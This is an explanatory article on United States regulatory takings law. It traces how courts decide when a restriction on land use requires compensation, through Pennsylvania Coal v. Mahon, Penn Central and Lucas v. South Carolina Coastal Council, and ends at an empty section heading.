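# Regulatory takings and the gradual restriction of what owners may do with their property

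## How a restriction on use can count as taking property

In United States law, a regulatory taking is a restriction on the use of property so severe that the government must pay for it as if it had taken the property. The owner still owns the property but may lose the right to build on it or mine it, for example. Most restrictions on land, including nearly all zoning, are not that severe, and owners bear the cost themselves. American courts have tried for about a century to determine which restrictions require payment, but they have not found a formula.

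### Buying land and restricting it

The Fifth Amendment ends with the Takings Clause, "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation", which the Fourteenth Amendment extends to the states. The clause presupposes eminent domain, the power to take private land for a road or a school whether or not the owner wants to sell. In an 1870s opinion reproduced on FindLaw, Justice William Strong argued that a government could not survive without that power, because one obstinate owner could stop it from doing its work.

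Normally the government goes to court before it takes property, in a proceeding called condemnation, and pays just compensation. This generally means fair market value, but there are exceptions. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Issues Terrible Takings Decision in Pung v. Isabella County*, criticised a ruling that lets local governments pay far less than market value for property they seize in tax foreclosures. Sometimes the government takes property first and offers nothing. The owner then has to sue, which lawyers call inverse condemnation because the usual roles are reversed. Regulatory takings claims usually reach court this way.

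The police power is a government's general power to restrict conduct and property for health, safety and welfare, normally without payment. Under the traditional distinction described in FindLaw's *Regulatory Takings*, a government uses eminent domain when the public needs the property, and the police power when the owner's use of it would hurt the public.

That distinction is clear enough when a town takes land for a highway or stops a gasworks from leaking, but much less clear in between. A field might be worth $500,000 to a builder and $20,000 to a farmer. If the town condemns the field to keep it open, it pays the owner $500,000. If it forbids building there instead, the owner keeps a field worth $20,000 and loses $480,000 without compensation. Neighbours who wanted the view get it either way. The public cannot use the restricted field, and a later council might lift the ban, but these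 differences matter very little to an owner who needs to sell this year. A town that can choose between the two methods also has a financial reason to restrict building rather than condemn the land.

Before 1922, an owner whose property lost value because of a regulation received no compensation. The Takings Clause covered only condemnation and cases where the government occupied or physically damaged property without condemning it. Legal Planet's *Reflections on a Century of "Regulatory Takings" Law* (2022) gives the example of a government dam that collapses and floods private land.

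The case of Joseph Hadacheck shows how large a fall in property value the courts would tolerate. Hadacheck bought land for its bed of fine clay and put up machinery there to make bricks. Los Angeles then annexed the area and banned brickmaking in it. According to Quimbee's *Hadacheck v. Sebastian*, a summary of the case for law students, the land was worth as much as $800,000 in commercial use and less than $60,000 for housing. On those figures, the ban destroyed more than 92 percent of the value. Hadacheck was convicted of a misdemeanor for breaking the ordinance and petitioned for release. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court refused, even though the brickyard had been lawful when it opened. The Court described the police power as among the least limitable powers of government and held that private interests must give way to the progress of the community. The ordinance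 still allowed clay to be dug, and the Court left open whether a ban on digging the clay and carting it elsewhere would be unconstitutional.

### Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon

A case about coal mining came seven years later. In 1878 the Pennsylvania Coal Company had sold the surface of a plot of land but kept the coal underneath and the right to remove all of it. In the deed, the buyer accepted the risk that the ground might sink and gave up any claim for damages. The Mahons owned a house on the land under this deed.

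Coal left in the ground supports the land and buildings above it. In May 1921 Pennsylvania passed the Kohler Act, which prohibited mining anthracite in a way that caused dwellings, factories, public buildings, streets or cemeteries to collapse. The Act exempted thinly settled townships, as well as land whose surface belonged to the owner of the coal and lay more than 150 feet from anyone else's improved property. A company could still mine all its coal if it kept the surface from collapsing. In Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon, the company's lawyers argued that artificial supports would cost more than the coal would sell for, so the Act in effect required the company to leave its coal in the ground. They also argued that Pennsylvania law treated the right to support as an estate in land, separate from the surface and the minerals, that could be bought and sold. In their view, the legislature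 had transferred that estate from the company to the Mahons, who owned the surface, without paying for it.

When the company gave notice that it would mine under the house, the Mahons sued to stop it, and the state's highest court ruled for them. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Pennsylvania Coal Company v. Mahon et al* (1922). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, conceded that "Government hardly could go on" if it had to pay for every loss of value caused by a change in the general law. Owners therefore hold some of the value of their property subject to an implied limitation. But this limitation must have limits, which depend partly on the size of the loss. Holmes wrote, in a sentence courts have quoted ever since, that property may be regulated to a certain extent, but "if regulation goes too far it will be recognized as a taking".

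Holmes had several reasons for thinking the Kohler Act went too far. The right to coal is valuable only because someone can mine it at a profit, so he thought that making mining commercially impracticable came very close to confiscating the coal. He weighed this loss against the interest in protecting one private house, whose occupants could keep themselves safe by moving out when the company gave notice. He also contrasted the Act with a law upheld in an earlier decision, which required neighbouring mines each to leave a pillar of coal along their common boundary as a barrier in case one of them was abandoned and flooded. Each owner gave up some coal and gained some protection for its workers, which Holmes called an "average reciprocity of advantage". The Kohler Act gave the company nothing in return, while giving people who had chosen to buy only the surface the support they had not bought.

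Holmes also worried about where the state's argument would end. Once people accept that the police power qualifies the protection of property, he wrote, human nature will extend the qualification "more and more until at last private property disappears". His worry was about a series of laws, but the rule he laid down tests each law separately.

Justice Louis Brandeis, the only dissenter, argued that a restriction protecting the public from danger is not a taking, because the state neither appropriates the property nor uses it. The state only stops the owner from doing harm, and it must lift the restriction if the use stops being harmful. Brandeis thought nobody would doubt that Pennsylvania could forbid mining that released poisonous gas, even if the state had not bought the coalfields, and he could not see why mining that made the ground collapse under houses was different. He also thought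 the demand for reciprocity was misplaced. The brewer, the brickmaker and the livery stable owner in earlier cases had received nothing in return for their losses except "the advantage of living and doing business in a civilized community", which the coal companies also had.

Brandeis's most damaging point was that the size of a loss depends on what it is compared with. Holmes had considered only the coal that the Act kept in the ground, all of which the company had lost. Brandeis would have compared the value of that coal with the value of the whole property, and the company had offered no evidence of what share it made up. He observed that an owner could not prevent a city from limiting the height of buildings by selling the air above a hundred feet to somebody else.

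Holmes's opinion gave no figure or method for telling when a law goes too far. Spiegelman, in *A Landmark Centennial From a Land Marked By the Past*, thinks the core of the decision is correct but faults Holmes for not explaining "too far". Brandeis's dividing line has not lasted. The Court has since said that the harmfulness of a use cannot determine whether restricting it requires payment. The Court also upheld a very similar Pennsylvania coal mining law 65 years after Holmes's decision.

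The Court in *Mahon* refused to let the Act stop the company from mining. It did not order Pennsylvania to pay anyone, but left the state free to buy the right of support.

### After Mahon

The decision changed less than its language suggests. In 1926 the Court heard its first zoning case, *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty*. A new ordinance barred industry from land that a real estate company had intended for industrial use. The company alleged that this had cut the land's value by 75 percent, from $10,000 to $2,500 an acre. The justices upheld the ordinance. They asked only whether it was clearly arbitrary and unreasonable, which is a due process test and does not provide for compensation. According to FindLaw, the Court then stayed out of land-use disputes until the 1970s, except for one case soon after *Euclid* about a tract that zoning had made nearly worthless. *The Constitutional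 Case Against Exclusionary Zoning* (Braver and Somin, 2024) argues that *Euclid* put restrictive zoning largely beyond constitutional challenge, under the Takings Clause as well as under due process, and that the Court should overturn it or cut it back severely.

Scholars have long argued over whether the Takings Clause covers regulation at all. *"Fairness and Justice" After Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council* (Lydigsen, 2004) quotes a 1996 study of colonial land-use law by the legal historian John Hart, which concluded that the framers left regulation out of the clause because they did not regard it as a taking. If Hart is right, the Supreme Court invented the idea that regulation can be a taking when it decided *Mahon* in 1922. Writers on the other side reply that property consists largely of the right to use a thing, so a ban on use takes part of what the clause protects. The coal company's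 lawyers had already made that argument in *Mahon*. Hart's evidence is good against the idea that the founders expected payment for ordinary controls on land. It is weaker on rules that leave an owner with almost nothing, because the founders may have been silent about such rules only because nobody had thought of them. *Mahon* remains the law, although historians still disagree.

*Mahon* did not explain why the government should pay. The Court gave a reason in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). A shipbuilder had defaulted on a contract for Navy boats, and the government took over the unfinished hulls. Unpaid suppliers held liens on the hulls, which are claims that a creditor can enforce against a particular thing, but nobody can enforce a lien against the United States. The Court held that the government had taken the liens and owed the suppliers for them. It explained that the clause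 is meant to stop the government from making a few people carry burdens that in fairness the public as a whole should carry. Judges cite this principle in almost every takings case. It directs attention to how a loss is distributed rather than how large it is, so a heavy loss spread over everyone looks better than a moderate one imposed on a single owner. But as Lydigsen points out, the principle gives a judge little more help than "too far" does in deciding when a regulation has become a taking.

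### The order in which a court asks its questions

The current framework for deciding when a regulation is a taking dates from *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005). Hawaii had capped the rent that oil companies could charge dealers who leased their service stations, and Chevron argued that the cap took its property because it would not achieve the legislature's aim. For 25 years the Court had repeated that a land-use rule is a taking if it fails to advance a legitimate public interest. In *Lingle* the Court rejected that test, because whether a law works doesn't show how heavily it burdens an owner or who else shares the burden. The Court said that the remaining tests all serve to identify restrictions equivalent in effect to an outright seizure or eviction.

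A court first asks whether there has been a physical taking, meaning a government seizure, occupation or authorised invasion of property. If so, the government must pay, however small the intrusion and however good the cause. In the leading case, *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court found a taking in a law that made landlords accept cable television equipment on their buildings, even though the equipment took up only about one and a half cubic feet on the outside of each building and did almost no economic harm. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court applied the rule to temporary access, in this case a California regulation that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. It allowed exceptions, including isolated trespasses and reasonable inspections required as a condition of a licence.

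A landlord with a cable box on the roof has a right to compensation, while an owner who, like Hadacheck, has lost nine-tenths of the land's value may have none. The Court defends this difference on the ground that an occupier takes away the owner's power to keep others out, and a rule about use does not. The presence of a cable box is also easy to prove, whereas a loss of value can be disputed.

Even the physical rule has unsettled limits. Lower courts disagree about whether the Takings Clause covers some acts under the police power, as when officers destroy an innocent person's building while pursuing a fugitive. One federal appeals court exempts all such destruction and another exempts it where it was necessary, according to Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026). In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to resolve the question, Law360's *Justices Decline To Consider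 Police Raid Takings Circuit Split* reported.

If nobody has entered or occupied the property, the court asks whether the regulation has left the land with no economically beneficial use. If it has, the government must pay under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), unless the owner never had the right to the forbidden use. Separate rules govern conditions on building permits, such as a demand that a developer hand over a strip of land for a road. Such a condition must relate to the project's effects and be roughly proportional to them.

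Courts judge all other restrictions under the balancing test of *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), weighing the facts of each case. These restrictions include height limits, minimum lot sizes, bans on a single trade, and nearly every rule that removes only some of an owner's options.

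## The balancing test for partial losses

The balancing test comes from *Penn Central Transportation Company v. City of New York* (1978), a U.S. Supreme Court case about an office tower over Grand Central Terminal. By then all 50 states and more than 500 municipalities had laws to preserve historic buildings. Preservationists and planners waited anxiously for the ruling, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Historic Preservation and the Takings Issue* (1978).

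### The tower over Grand Central

New York City passed its Landmarks Preservation Law in 1965. An 11-member commission could designate as a landmark any building at least 30 years old that had special historical or aesthetic interest. The owner then had to keep the exterior in good repair and needed the commission's approval to alter it or to build anything on the site. In August 1967 the commission designated Grand Central Terminal, an eight-storey beaux-arts building that had opened in 1913. Its owner, the Penn Central Transportation Company, opposed the designation but did not challenge it in court.

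In January 1968 Penn Central leased the space above the terminal to a developer for 50 years. The developer promised $1 million a year during construction and at least $3 million a year afterwards. The tower would have displaced shops and other concessions that brought in $700,000 to $1 million a year in net rent. Penn Central therefore stood to gain at most $300,000 a year during construction and at least $2 million a year afterwards.

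The architect Marcel Breuer drew up two plans, both of which apparently met the ordinary zoning rules. One put a 55-storey tower, four times the terminal's height, on the terminal's roof. The other, for a 53-storey building, required tearing down part of the terminal, including the façade on 42nd Street. The commission heard more than 80 witnesses over four days and rejected both. It called the first plan "nothing more than an aesthetic joke" and thought the second would destroy what the law was meant to protect. Penn Central did not submit a smaller design. It sued, claiming that the city had taken its property. The company won at trial, lost two appeals in the New York courts, and then lost in the Supreme Court by six votes to three.

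By the time the case reached the justices, Penn Central had conceded that preserving landmarks was a proper aim for a city, that the restrictions were a suitable way to do it, and that the terminal could earn a reasonable return as it stood. In the state courts the company had produced accounts showing losses for 1969 and 1971, but an appeals court found that it had charged some of the railway's costs to the real estate business and counted no rent for the vast space the railway used. The company was left arguing for a very broad rule, under which any substantial restriction on an individually chosen landmark would require payment. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, replied that this rule would invalidate every comparable landmark law in the country.

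Brennan then considered how heavily the law burdened the site, comparing the loss with the whole city block rather than with the air above the station. He found that Penn Central could go on using the terminal as it had for 65 years, at a reasonable profit. The commission had rejected only two very tall towers, and the company's lawyer admitted at oral argument that the commission had never ruled out a building of about 20 storeys. The city also let Penn Central transfer its unused development rights to at least eight nearby parcels, one or two of which suited new office buildings. Brennan conceded that these rights might not have been just compensation if there had been a taking, but he thought they lightened the burden. In a closing footnote he limited the ruling to the evidence before the Court. The city had agreed that Penn Central could seek relief if the terminal ever stopped being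 economically viable.

Brennan admitted that the Court had never found a "set formula" for deciding when fairness requires payment. He wrote that its inquiries were "essentially ad hoc", but that in older cases it had given particular weight to the economic impact on the owner, the owner's investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. Lower courts have treated these as a three-factor test ever since.

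### Economic impact

A court usually begins with how much the restriction costs the owner. One common measure is the share of the property's value that has gone:

loss fraction = (value before − value after) ÷ value before

Suppose a lot is worth $900,000 under zoning that allows twelve flats. The town then downzones it, which means lowering the density or range of permitted uses, so that the owner may build only one house. The lot is now worth $360,000, so the owner has lost $540,000, or 60 percent of its original value. If the town also gave the owner saleable development rights worth $90,000, a court that followed Brennan would count them against the loss, reducing it to 50 percent.

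Neither figure is likely to be enough on its own. Brennan cited *Euclid* and *Hadacheck* to show that a fall in value does not by itself make a restriction a taking. The owner in *Euclid* alleged a loss of 75 percent, and Brennan put the loss in *Hadacheck* at 87.5 percent, though the valuations quoted earlier imply slightly more. Penn Central did not dispute this principle, but the precedents are weaker than Brennan made them look, because *Euclid* was a due process case and *Hadacheck* came before *Mahon*.

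In a newer example, a Hawaii state commission returned a tract of rocky lava to agricultural use, although the land could not be farmed. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2021), an advocacy group, the owner presented unrebutted evidence that the order had cut the land's value by about 83 percent. The loss was temporary, because Hawaii's supreme court later struck down the order under state law. A jury found a taking, but a federal appeals court overturned the verdict.

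No set percentage makes a partial loss a taking, so a court may reject a claim at 90 percent or find a taking at 60. Brennan did not calculate a percentage for the terminal and relied on Penn Central's ability to earn a reasonable return. Justice William Rehnquist complained in dissent that the majority had worded the standard in three ways: whether the impact was unduly harsh, whether the owner could earn a reasonable return on its investment, and whether the property was economically viable.

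Whether the test is worded in terms of market value or the owner's return can decide a case. Suppose an owner bought a warehouse long ago for $200,000. It would be worth $2 million as the site of a tower and is worth $400,000 if it has to remain a warehouse, so a ban on towers removes 80 percent of its value. But if the warehouse brings in $24,000 a year after expenses, the owner still earns 12 percent on the original investment, which looks reasonable. Owners of old buildings therefore do much worse when a court looks at returns.

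Whichever measure a court uses, the owner has to supply the evidence. In *Goldblatt v. Hempstead* (1962), a town banned digging below the water table and so closed a sand and gravel pit that had operated since 1927. The owner offered no proof that the land was worth less as a result, and the Court upheld the ban.

### Investment-backed expectations

Investment-backed expectations are the uses of property an owner could reasonably count on, given the law and facts when they committed their money. Two owners who lose the same amount can therefore have claims of very different strength. In the downzoning example, an owner who paid close to $900,000 when the zoning allowed flats, and then spent money on drawings and permits, has a good argument. Someone who inherited the lot and had vaguely thought of building there has a weaker one. Someone who buys after the restriction usually has an even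 weaker claim, though not a hopeless one.

Brennan's model of a frustrated expectation was *Mahon*, where the deed reserved the right to remove the coal and so showed what the coal company had counted on. Penn Central had nothing comparable. Brennan took Penn Central's main expectation to be the existing use of the terminal as a railway station with shops and offices, and the landmark law did not interfere with that use. He rejected the argument that an owner can prove a taking simply by showing that it has lost a development right it believed it had.

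In Penn Central's favour, the terminal's original design included a 20-storey tower, and its builders had put columns in the foundations to carry one. Brennan recorded this in a footnote and gave it no weight as an expectation, though it would have supported a claim if the commission had refused a 20-storey building. Penn Central signed the lease five months after the designation, when it already needed the commission's permission to build. Brennan did not rely on the date, but it makes the promised rent poor evidence of what anyone could have counted on before the restriction.

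Rehnquist thought it irrelevant that Penn Central had not yet used the air above the station. He quoted an 1879 decision holding that land should be valued by the uses it suits, including those an owner may reasonably expect in the immediate future. On that view, the right to build the tower was part of the company's property, because the zoning allowed the tower and a developer was ready to pay for it.

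This factor is also somewhat circular, because what an owner can reasonably expect depends on the law, which the government has changed. If a town often announces that it may tighten its zoning, later buyers have less reason to expect the rules to stay the same, and the town's restrictions become easier to defend. Courts can limit the problem by looking at the rules in force when the owner invested. That protects an owner from a sudden change but does much less for someone who buys where the rules keep changing.

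### The character of the government's action

The third factor is the kind of burden rather than its size. Brennan wrote that courts will find a taking more readily when the government physically invades property than when a public programme adjusts "the benefits and burdens of economic life to promote the common good". His example of an invasion was *United States v. Causby* (1946), in which military aircraft flew so low over a farm that the owners could no longer keep chickens there. Penn Central argued that New York had likewise taken the air above the terminal for its own purposes. Brennan disagreed because the city was only stopping anyone from building in the air, not using it.

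*Loretto* and *Cedar Point* have since removed most invasions from the balancing test. Wolf (2026), in *Cornerstones and Keystones*, counts *Cedar Point* among six decisions in which the Court under Chief Justice John Roberts has overruled a takings precedent "by stealth", without admitting it. For an ordinary restriction on use, the character factor now depends mainly on how the burden is distributed.

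One consideration is reciprocity of advantage, the benefit an owner receives because neighbours are bound by the same restriction. If the town in the example downzones a whole district, the owner of the $900,000 lot cannot build flats, but neither can anyone next door. The quieter street makes up for some of the loss, and the lot's new value of $360,000 already includes whatever buyers will pay for that benefit. Holmes wrote of an "average" reciprocity, so the benefit need not match the loss for each owner. The Court has never settled how closely it has to match. Brennan accepted a general benefit to the city, while Rehnquist wanted one that went specifically to the restricted owners.

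If the town downzones only that lot and not the rest of the street, the owner bears the whole loss and gets nothing in return. Lawyers call this reverse spot zoning, and Brennan agreed that it is improper. He thought landmark designation was different because the commission applied the same criteria to buildings all over the city, and because an owner could ask a court to review an arbitrary decision.

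A law can still impose heavy losses on a few people without being a taking. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), a Virginia official ordered landowners to cut down their ornamental red cedars, which carried a fungus that killed nearby apple trees. The owners could keep the timber and recover the cost of felling, but got nothing for the standing trees or the fall in the value of their land. The Court unanimously upheld the order, reasoning that a state may destroy one kind of property to save another that it considers more valuable to the public.

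*Lingle* removed one element of this factor, Brennan's suggestion that a restriction might be a taking if it was not reasonably necessary to achieve a substantial public purpose. Whether a restriction is reasonably necessary may still matter under the Due Process Clause.

Courts have been slower to stop counting a law's good purpose in the government's favour. WDET's *Michigan Supreme Court sides with state in COVID-19 shutdown cases* describes how Michigan's Court of Claims applied the test to businesses that the state had closed during the pandemic. The court found that the closures had hurt the businesses and upset their expectations, but only for a short time, and that the aim of stopping the spread of Covid-19 was compelling. Counting that aim is hard to reconcile with *Lingle*, because a compelling aim does not reduce a business's loss or spread it over more people. It fits better with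 Brandeis's view in *Mahon* that a state owes nothing for preventing danger.

### Who should pay for a landmark

In his dissent, which Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justice John Paul Stevens joined, Rehnquist objected mainly that the city had singled out a few owners. New York had more than a million buildings and had made landmarks of about 400, some of them already publicly owned. He estimated that Penn Central was losing several million dollars a year for the benefit of everyone who liked looking at the station. If the city had spread the cost over its whole population, he wrote, each person would have paid a few cents a year. The lease suggests a somewhat higher but still trivial figure. Divided among the roughly seven million New Yorkers at the time, $2 million a year in lost rent comes to nearly 30 cents each.

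Rehnquist accepted that a government can impose a loss without paying when it stops an owner from injuring others, or when it restricts a broad group of owners who benefit from one another's restrictions, as in zoning. He thought the landmark law met neither condition. The tower would have complied with the zoning and safety rules, and Penn Central got no comparable benefit from the preservation of 400 scattered buildings. The law also required the company to maintain the terminal at its own expense, which ordinary zoning does not do. He observed that Penn Central could not develop its property essentially because its architects had done too good a job. Such a law can give owners a reason to spoil a fine building before the commission notices it.

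The majority answered that Penn Central did benefit. The law covered more than 400 landmarks and 31 historic districts, many of them close to the terminal, and the city council had concluded that preserving them helped all New Yorkers, economically and otherwise. Brennan saw no reason to reject that judgment. He accepted that the company probably felt more burdened than benefited, but the owners of the brickyard in *Hadacheck*, the Virginia cedars and the land in *Euclid* had felt the same and lost their cases.

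Rehnquist replied that the earlier owners had been harming their neighbours. Brennan pointed out that their activities were lawful until the legislature intervened, and that growing cedars was not blameworthy. In his view, those cases rested on a policy that benefited the public widely and applied to everyone in the same position, as the landmark law did.

Brennan had the stronger argument on precedent. If an unequal burden were enough to require payment, much zoning would have been unconstitutional since 1926. But Rehnquist's case is stronger on fairness, which is the clause's purpose according to *Armstrong*. A benefit that every New Yorker shares does not explain why one company should pay so much more for it than the rest. Governments could also preserve buildings and compensate the owners, and Rehnquist listed states and cities that did so by buying the right to keep a façade unaltered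 or by giving tax relief. He would have sent the case back to the New York courts to decide whether the transferable rights were full payment.

### The case for and against balancing

The Hawaii owner, Bridge Aina Le'a, asked the Supreme Court to restore the jury's verdict, but the Court declined in 2021. In a dissent reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Rejects Opportunity to Reconsider Penn Central*, Justice Clarence Thomas called the test a "standardless standard" that nobody knows how to apply. Brennan had identified three factors without saying how much each one counts or how strong it must be, and under later cases, courts must also weigh all other relevant circumstances. Thomas wrote that the Court should either say that regulatory takings do not exist or make clear when one occurs, but he did not insist that owners should win more often.

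Thomas's main evidence was the case itself. After an eight-day trial, the jury, using instructions both sides had endorsed, found a taking, and the trial judge thought the facts supported it. The appeals court applied the same law to the same facts and held that no reasonable jury could have reached that verdict. One reversal proves little, since appeals courts overturn juries in every area of law, but this appeals court did not consider the question close, even though the judge and jury who had heard all the evidence disagreed with it.

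Dissatisfaction with the test extends well beyond property-rights advocates. Thomas quoted the law professor John Echeverria, who generally defends land-use regulation, as saying that the test is so vague that it "invites unprincipled, subjective decision making".

Defenders of balancing argue that fairness depends on too many things to fit into a formula. If the Court announced that any loss above 80 percent is a taking, a town could impose a 79 percent loss without paying compensation, and cases would become disputes between appraisers over the last few points. The rule would also ignore the concern in *Armstrong* about how a burden is distributed. A 60 percent loss that every owner in a valley bears to keep all of them from flooding differs from a 60 percent loss that one owner bears to preserve other people's view. The character factor lets a court distinguish these cases, which a percentage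 alone would treat the same. Firm rules also produce odd results, as they did with the cable box in *Loretto*.

This is a good argument for considering several factors but a weaker one for leaving them unweighted. The Court could keep all three and still presume, for instance, that a permanent loss of more than half an owner's value, imposed on a single owner, is a taking unless the government shows otherwise. It has not tried any such rule in nearly half a century, though one would let owners and towns predict the outcome of more cases and still let judges deal with unusual ones.

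### Attempts to replace the test

The most direct recent challenge came from a Michigan gym that a state order had closed to customers for six months in 2020. In January 2025 its lawyers asked the Supreme Court to clarify *Penn Central* or overrule it. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Ellison, Houghton and La Fetra (2025) wrote that the Michigan judges who considered the case had disagreed about what the factors mean, which facts are relevant, which factor comes first and how to balance them. The lawyers also complained that the test virtually guarantees too little protection for owners. That complaint is in some tension with the charge that the test is unpredictable, because owners usually lose, so a lawyer can often predict the result even when the court's reasoning is hard to predict.

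The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in a supporting brief that the test was "born of happenstance, not reason". The Court refused to hear the case on June 2, 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *The Gym 24/7 Fitness, LLC v. Michigan*, 2025), and turned away a second Michigan petition the same day. Such a refusal sets no precedent, but it leaves *Penn Central* in force.

Other challengers want courts to apply the test to fewer kinds of cases. A 2014 federal law allowed certain struggling pension plans to cut benefits that retirees had already earned, and a class of retirees sued for compensation. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most large money claims against the United States, held that the law was not a physical taking and that the retirees had not proved a regulatory one. In February 2026, a retiree's widow, the Manhattan Institute and several law professors filed briefs urging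 the Supreme Court to take the case, according to Mealey's (*Amici Urge High Court To Review Federal Circuit Takings Ruling In Pension*, 2026). One argument for the retirees is that a test designed for land-use decisions should not apply when a government cuts money owed under a contract.

The law professor Richard Epstein would go much further. In a May 2026 essay for the Civitas Institute, he argued that the distinction between regulatory and physical takings has "no constitutional or logical pedigree". Without that distinction, a ban on building would need the same justification as a seizure of land. Wolf fears something close to that outcome and warns that the Court could gradually dismantle the police power if it continues in the direction of its recent decisions.

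## The rule for total loss of use

When a regulation leaves land with no economically beneficial use, lawyers call it a total taking. The government must normally pay the owner, and courts do not apply the balancing test. The U.S. Supreme Court set this rule in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a dispute over two empty lots near a beach.

### Two lots on the Isle of Palms

David Lucas was a contractor and part-owner of a development on the Isle of Palms, a barrier island near Charleston. In 1986 he paid $975,000 for two of the development's last four vacant lots, intending to build a house on each, as the owners next door had done. Prices there had risen fast, and one of the lots, which had sold for $96,660 in 1979, cost Lucas $475,000. The zoning allowed houses, and he did not need a coastal permit because the lots were about 300 feet from the water.

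In 1988 South Carolina passed the Beachfront Management Act, which required a state agency, the Coastal Council, to draw a line through the furthest inland points that erosion had reached in the previous 40 years. The Act banned building anything habitable seaward of that line or within 20 feet landward of it. Both of Lucas's lots lay entirely seaward of the line, where the Act allowed him little more than a narrow walkway and a small deck. The state had reason to worry about houses there. Justice Harry Blackmun noted in dissent that the lots had been under water between 1957 and 1963, and Hurricane Hugo killed 29 people in South Carolina the year after the Act passed.

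Lucas did not dispute that the Act was valid or that new building damaged the beach, but he argued that the state had to pay him because the Act had made his lots worthless. The trial judge found the lots "valueless" and awarded him $1,232,387.50. The state's highest court reversed, holding that a state owes nothing when it prevents serious public harm, however much the owner loses. In June 1992 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for five justices, and Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed with the result but not the reasoning.

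The finding that the lots were worthless was doubtful. Lucas's appraiser had never considered what they would sell for without a house. Blackmun pointed out that Lucas could still swim and camp there, live in a trailer, or sell to a neighbour. Kennedy called the finding "curious", and Justice David Souter would have dismissed the case rather than build a constitutional rule on a finding the Court could not review. Scalia accepted the finding because the state had not challenged it when opposing the Court's review.

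In 1990, while the case was still in the state courts, South Carolina had amended the Act to allow special permits for houses, so Lucas's loss was perhaps only temporary. In November 1992, in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council*, the South Carolina Supreme Court told the trial judge to work out what Lucas had lost since 1988. The state settled by buying the lots and soon sold them to a developer. The economist William Fischel (2000), in *A Photographic Update on Lucas v South Carolina Coastal Council*, reported after a visit that one lot had a house of about 5,000 square feet. A lawyer who had handled Lucas's sale told Fischel that state officials had wanted a permit for the largest possible house so that the land would sell for more. Reilly (2017), in *How a 1992 high court ruling eroded regulatory might*, reported that by June 2017 both lots had houses, with sandbags piled in front.

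Once the state had to pay to keep the lots empty, it preferred to sell them. This suggests that officials had been more willing to protect the beach at Lucas's expense than at the state's. It does not show that the original ban was pointless, because two gaps in a row of houses protect a beach much less than a ban along the whole coast.

### The reasons for the rule

Scalia held that landowners who must "sacrifice all economically beneficial uses in the name of the common good" have suffered a taking. A court applying this rule does not weigh the public purpose against the loss. The rule covers land but not movable goods, because Scalia thought people who own goods for sale should expect that a new law might make those goods worthless. A state can repeal a ban to limit what it owes, but it must still pay for the time the ban was in force.

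Scalia admitted that the Court had stated this rule in earlier cases without justifying it. His first justification was that, to the owner, losing every beneficial use of land is equivalent to having the government seize it. He quoted the English jurist Edward Coke, who had asked what land is "but the profit thereof". Justice John Paul Stevens, the other dissenter, replied that the same reasoning would apply to partial losses. To an owner, a regulation that halves the value of a lot is equivalent to the seizure of half the lot, yet the Court does not treat a 50 percent loss as a taking in itself.

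Scalia also relied on reciprocity of advantage. Courts normally assume that a legislature is adjusting benefits and burdens so that everyone gains something on average, but this is hard to believe of an owner who has no use of the land left. Holmes had feared that the government could not function if it had to pay for every loss, but Scalia did not think this applied to total losses, because they are rare. Stevens answered that the government could afford to pay for any small class of losses, so rarity does not explain why it should pay for total losses in particular.

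Scalia's remaining reason was the risk that a government would put private land to public use while claiming to prevent harm. A total ban on building usually requires the owner to leave the land in its natural state, which gives the public much the same open space as a nature reserve. Scalia cited federal and state laws that let governments buy scenic easements, which are rights to stop an owner from building. South Carolina had obtained something similar without paying for it.

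Stevens agreed that governments should not single out a few owners, but he denied that singling out has much to do with the size of the loss. A law can cause one targeted owner a modest loss, while a general law can ruin a whole trade. He thought the Act did not single anyone out, because it governed the entire coast and also restricted people who already had houses, such as by barring them from repairing their seawalls or rebuilding a house destroyed beyond repair. Scalia replied that a law aimed at land does not gain immunity by "plundering landowners generally". Kennedy added that South Carolina had waited until most of the lots had houses, so the whole burden of the building ban fell on the few that remained.

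Scalia's best reason for the rule is the risk that a regulation disguises a public use of the land, and the later resale of the lots supports it. But a regulation that leaves an owner with a tenth of the land's value can also disguise a public use, so this reason does not justify limiting the rule to total losses.

### Preventing harm and conferring a benefit

South Carolina's defence was essentially the one Brandeis had offered in *Mahon*, that a state owes nothing for stopping an owner from doing harm. Scalia rejected it because almost any restriction can be described either as preventing a harm or as conferring a benefit. The ban on Lucas's houses prevented harm to the dunes, but it also gave the public a nature reserve. The legislature had used both descriptions in its findings, citing protection from storms as well as wildlife and coastal tourism, which brought in about two-thirds of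 the state's tourism revenue.

Scalia's best evidence was a pair of state cases about filling in wetlands. A New Hampshire court held that the state could forbid filling without paying the owner, because the fill would deprive nearby habitats and fisheries of support. A Connecticut court required payment for a similar ban, though it called preserving marshland a laudable goal. Scalia concluded that whether people call a use harmful depends on how much they value what it displaces. If a legislature could avoid paying by citing a harm, he wrote, the test would amount to whether the legislature "has a stupid staff".

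Blackmun accused Scalia of discarding a century of precedent. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), for instance, the Court had upheld a ban on brewing that destroyed the value of existing breweries. Scalia answered that the owners in such cases could still have put their land to other uses. Most of them could have, but Blackmun was right that the Court had not relied on that fact. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Looking Back on Lucas* also finds that Scalia had no compelling reason to set aside the Court's older statements about a government's power to limit harmful uses.

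Blackmun also objected that Scalia's own approach still depended on judgments about harm. Under Scalia's exception, a state need not pay if the forbidden use is a nuisance, and judges decide what is a nuisance by asking whether it does harm. "There is nothing magical in the reasoning of judges long dead", Blackmun wrote. Scalia conceded that judges have some leeway, but he thought they have far less than a legislature that writes its own reasons. This is a fair defence of letting courts decide, because precedents bind them and the money at stake is not theirs, but harm is no more objective when judges assess it than when legislatures do.

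### What was already in the title

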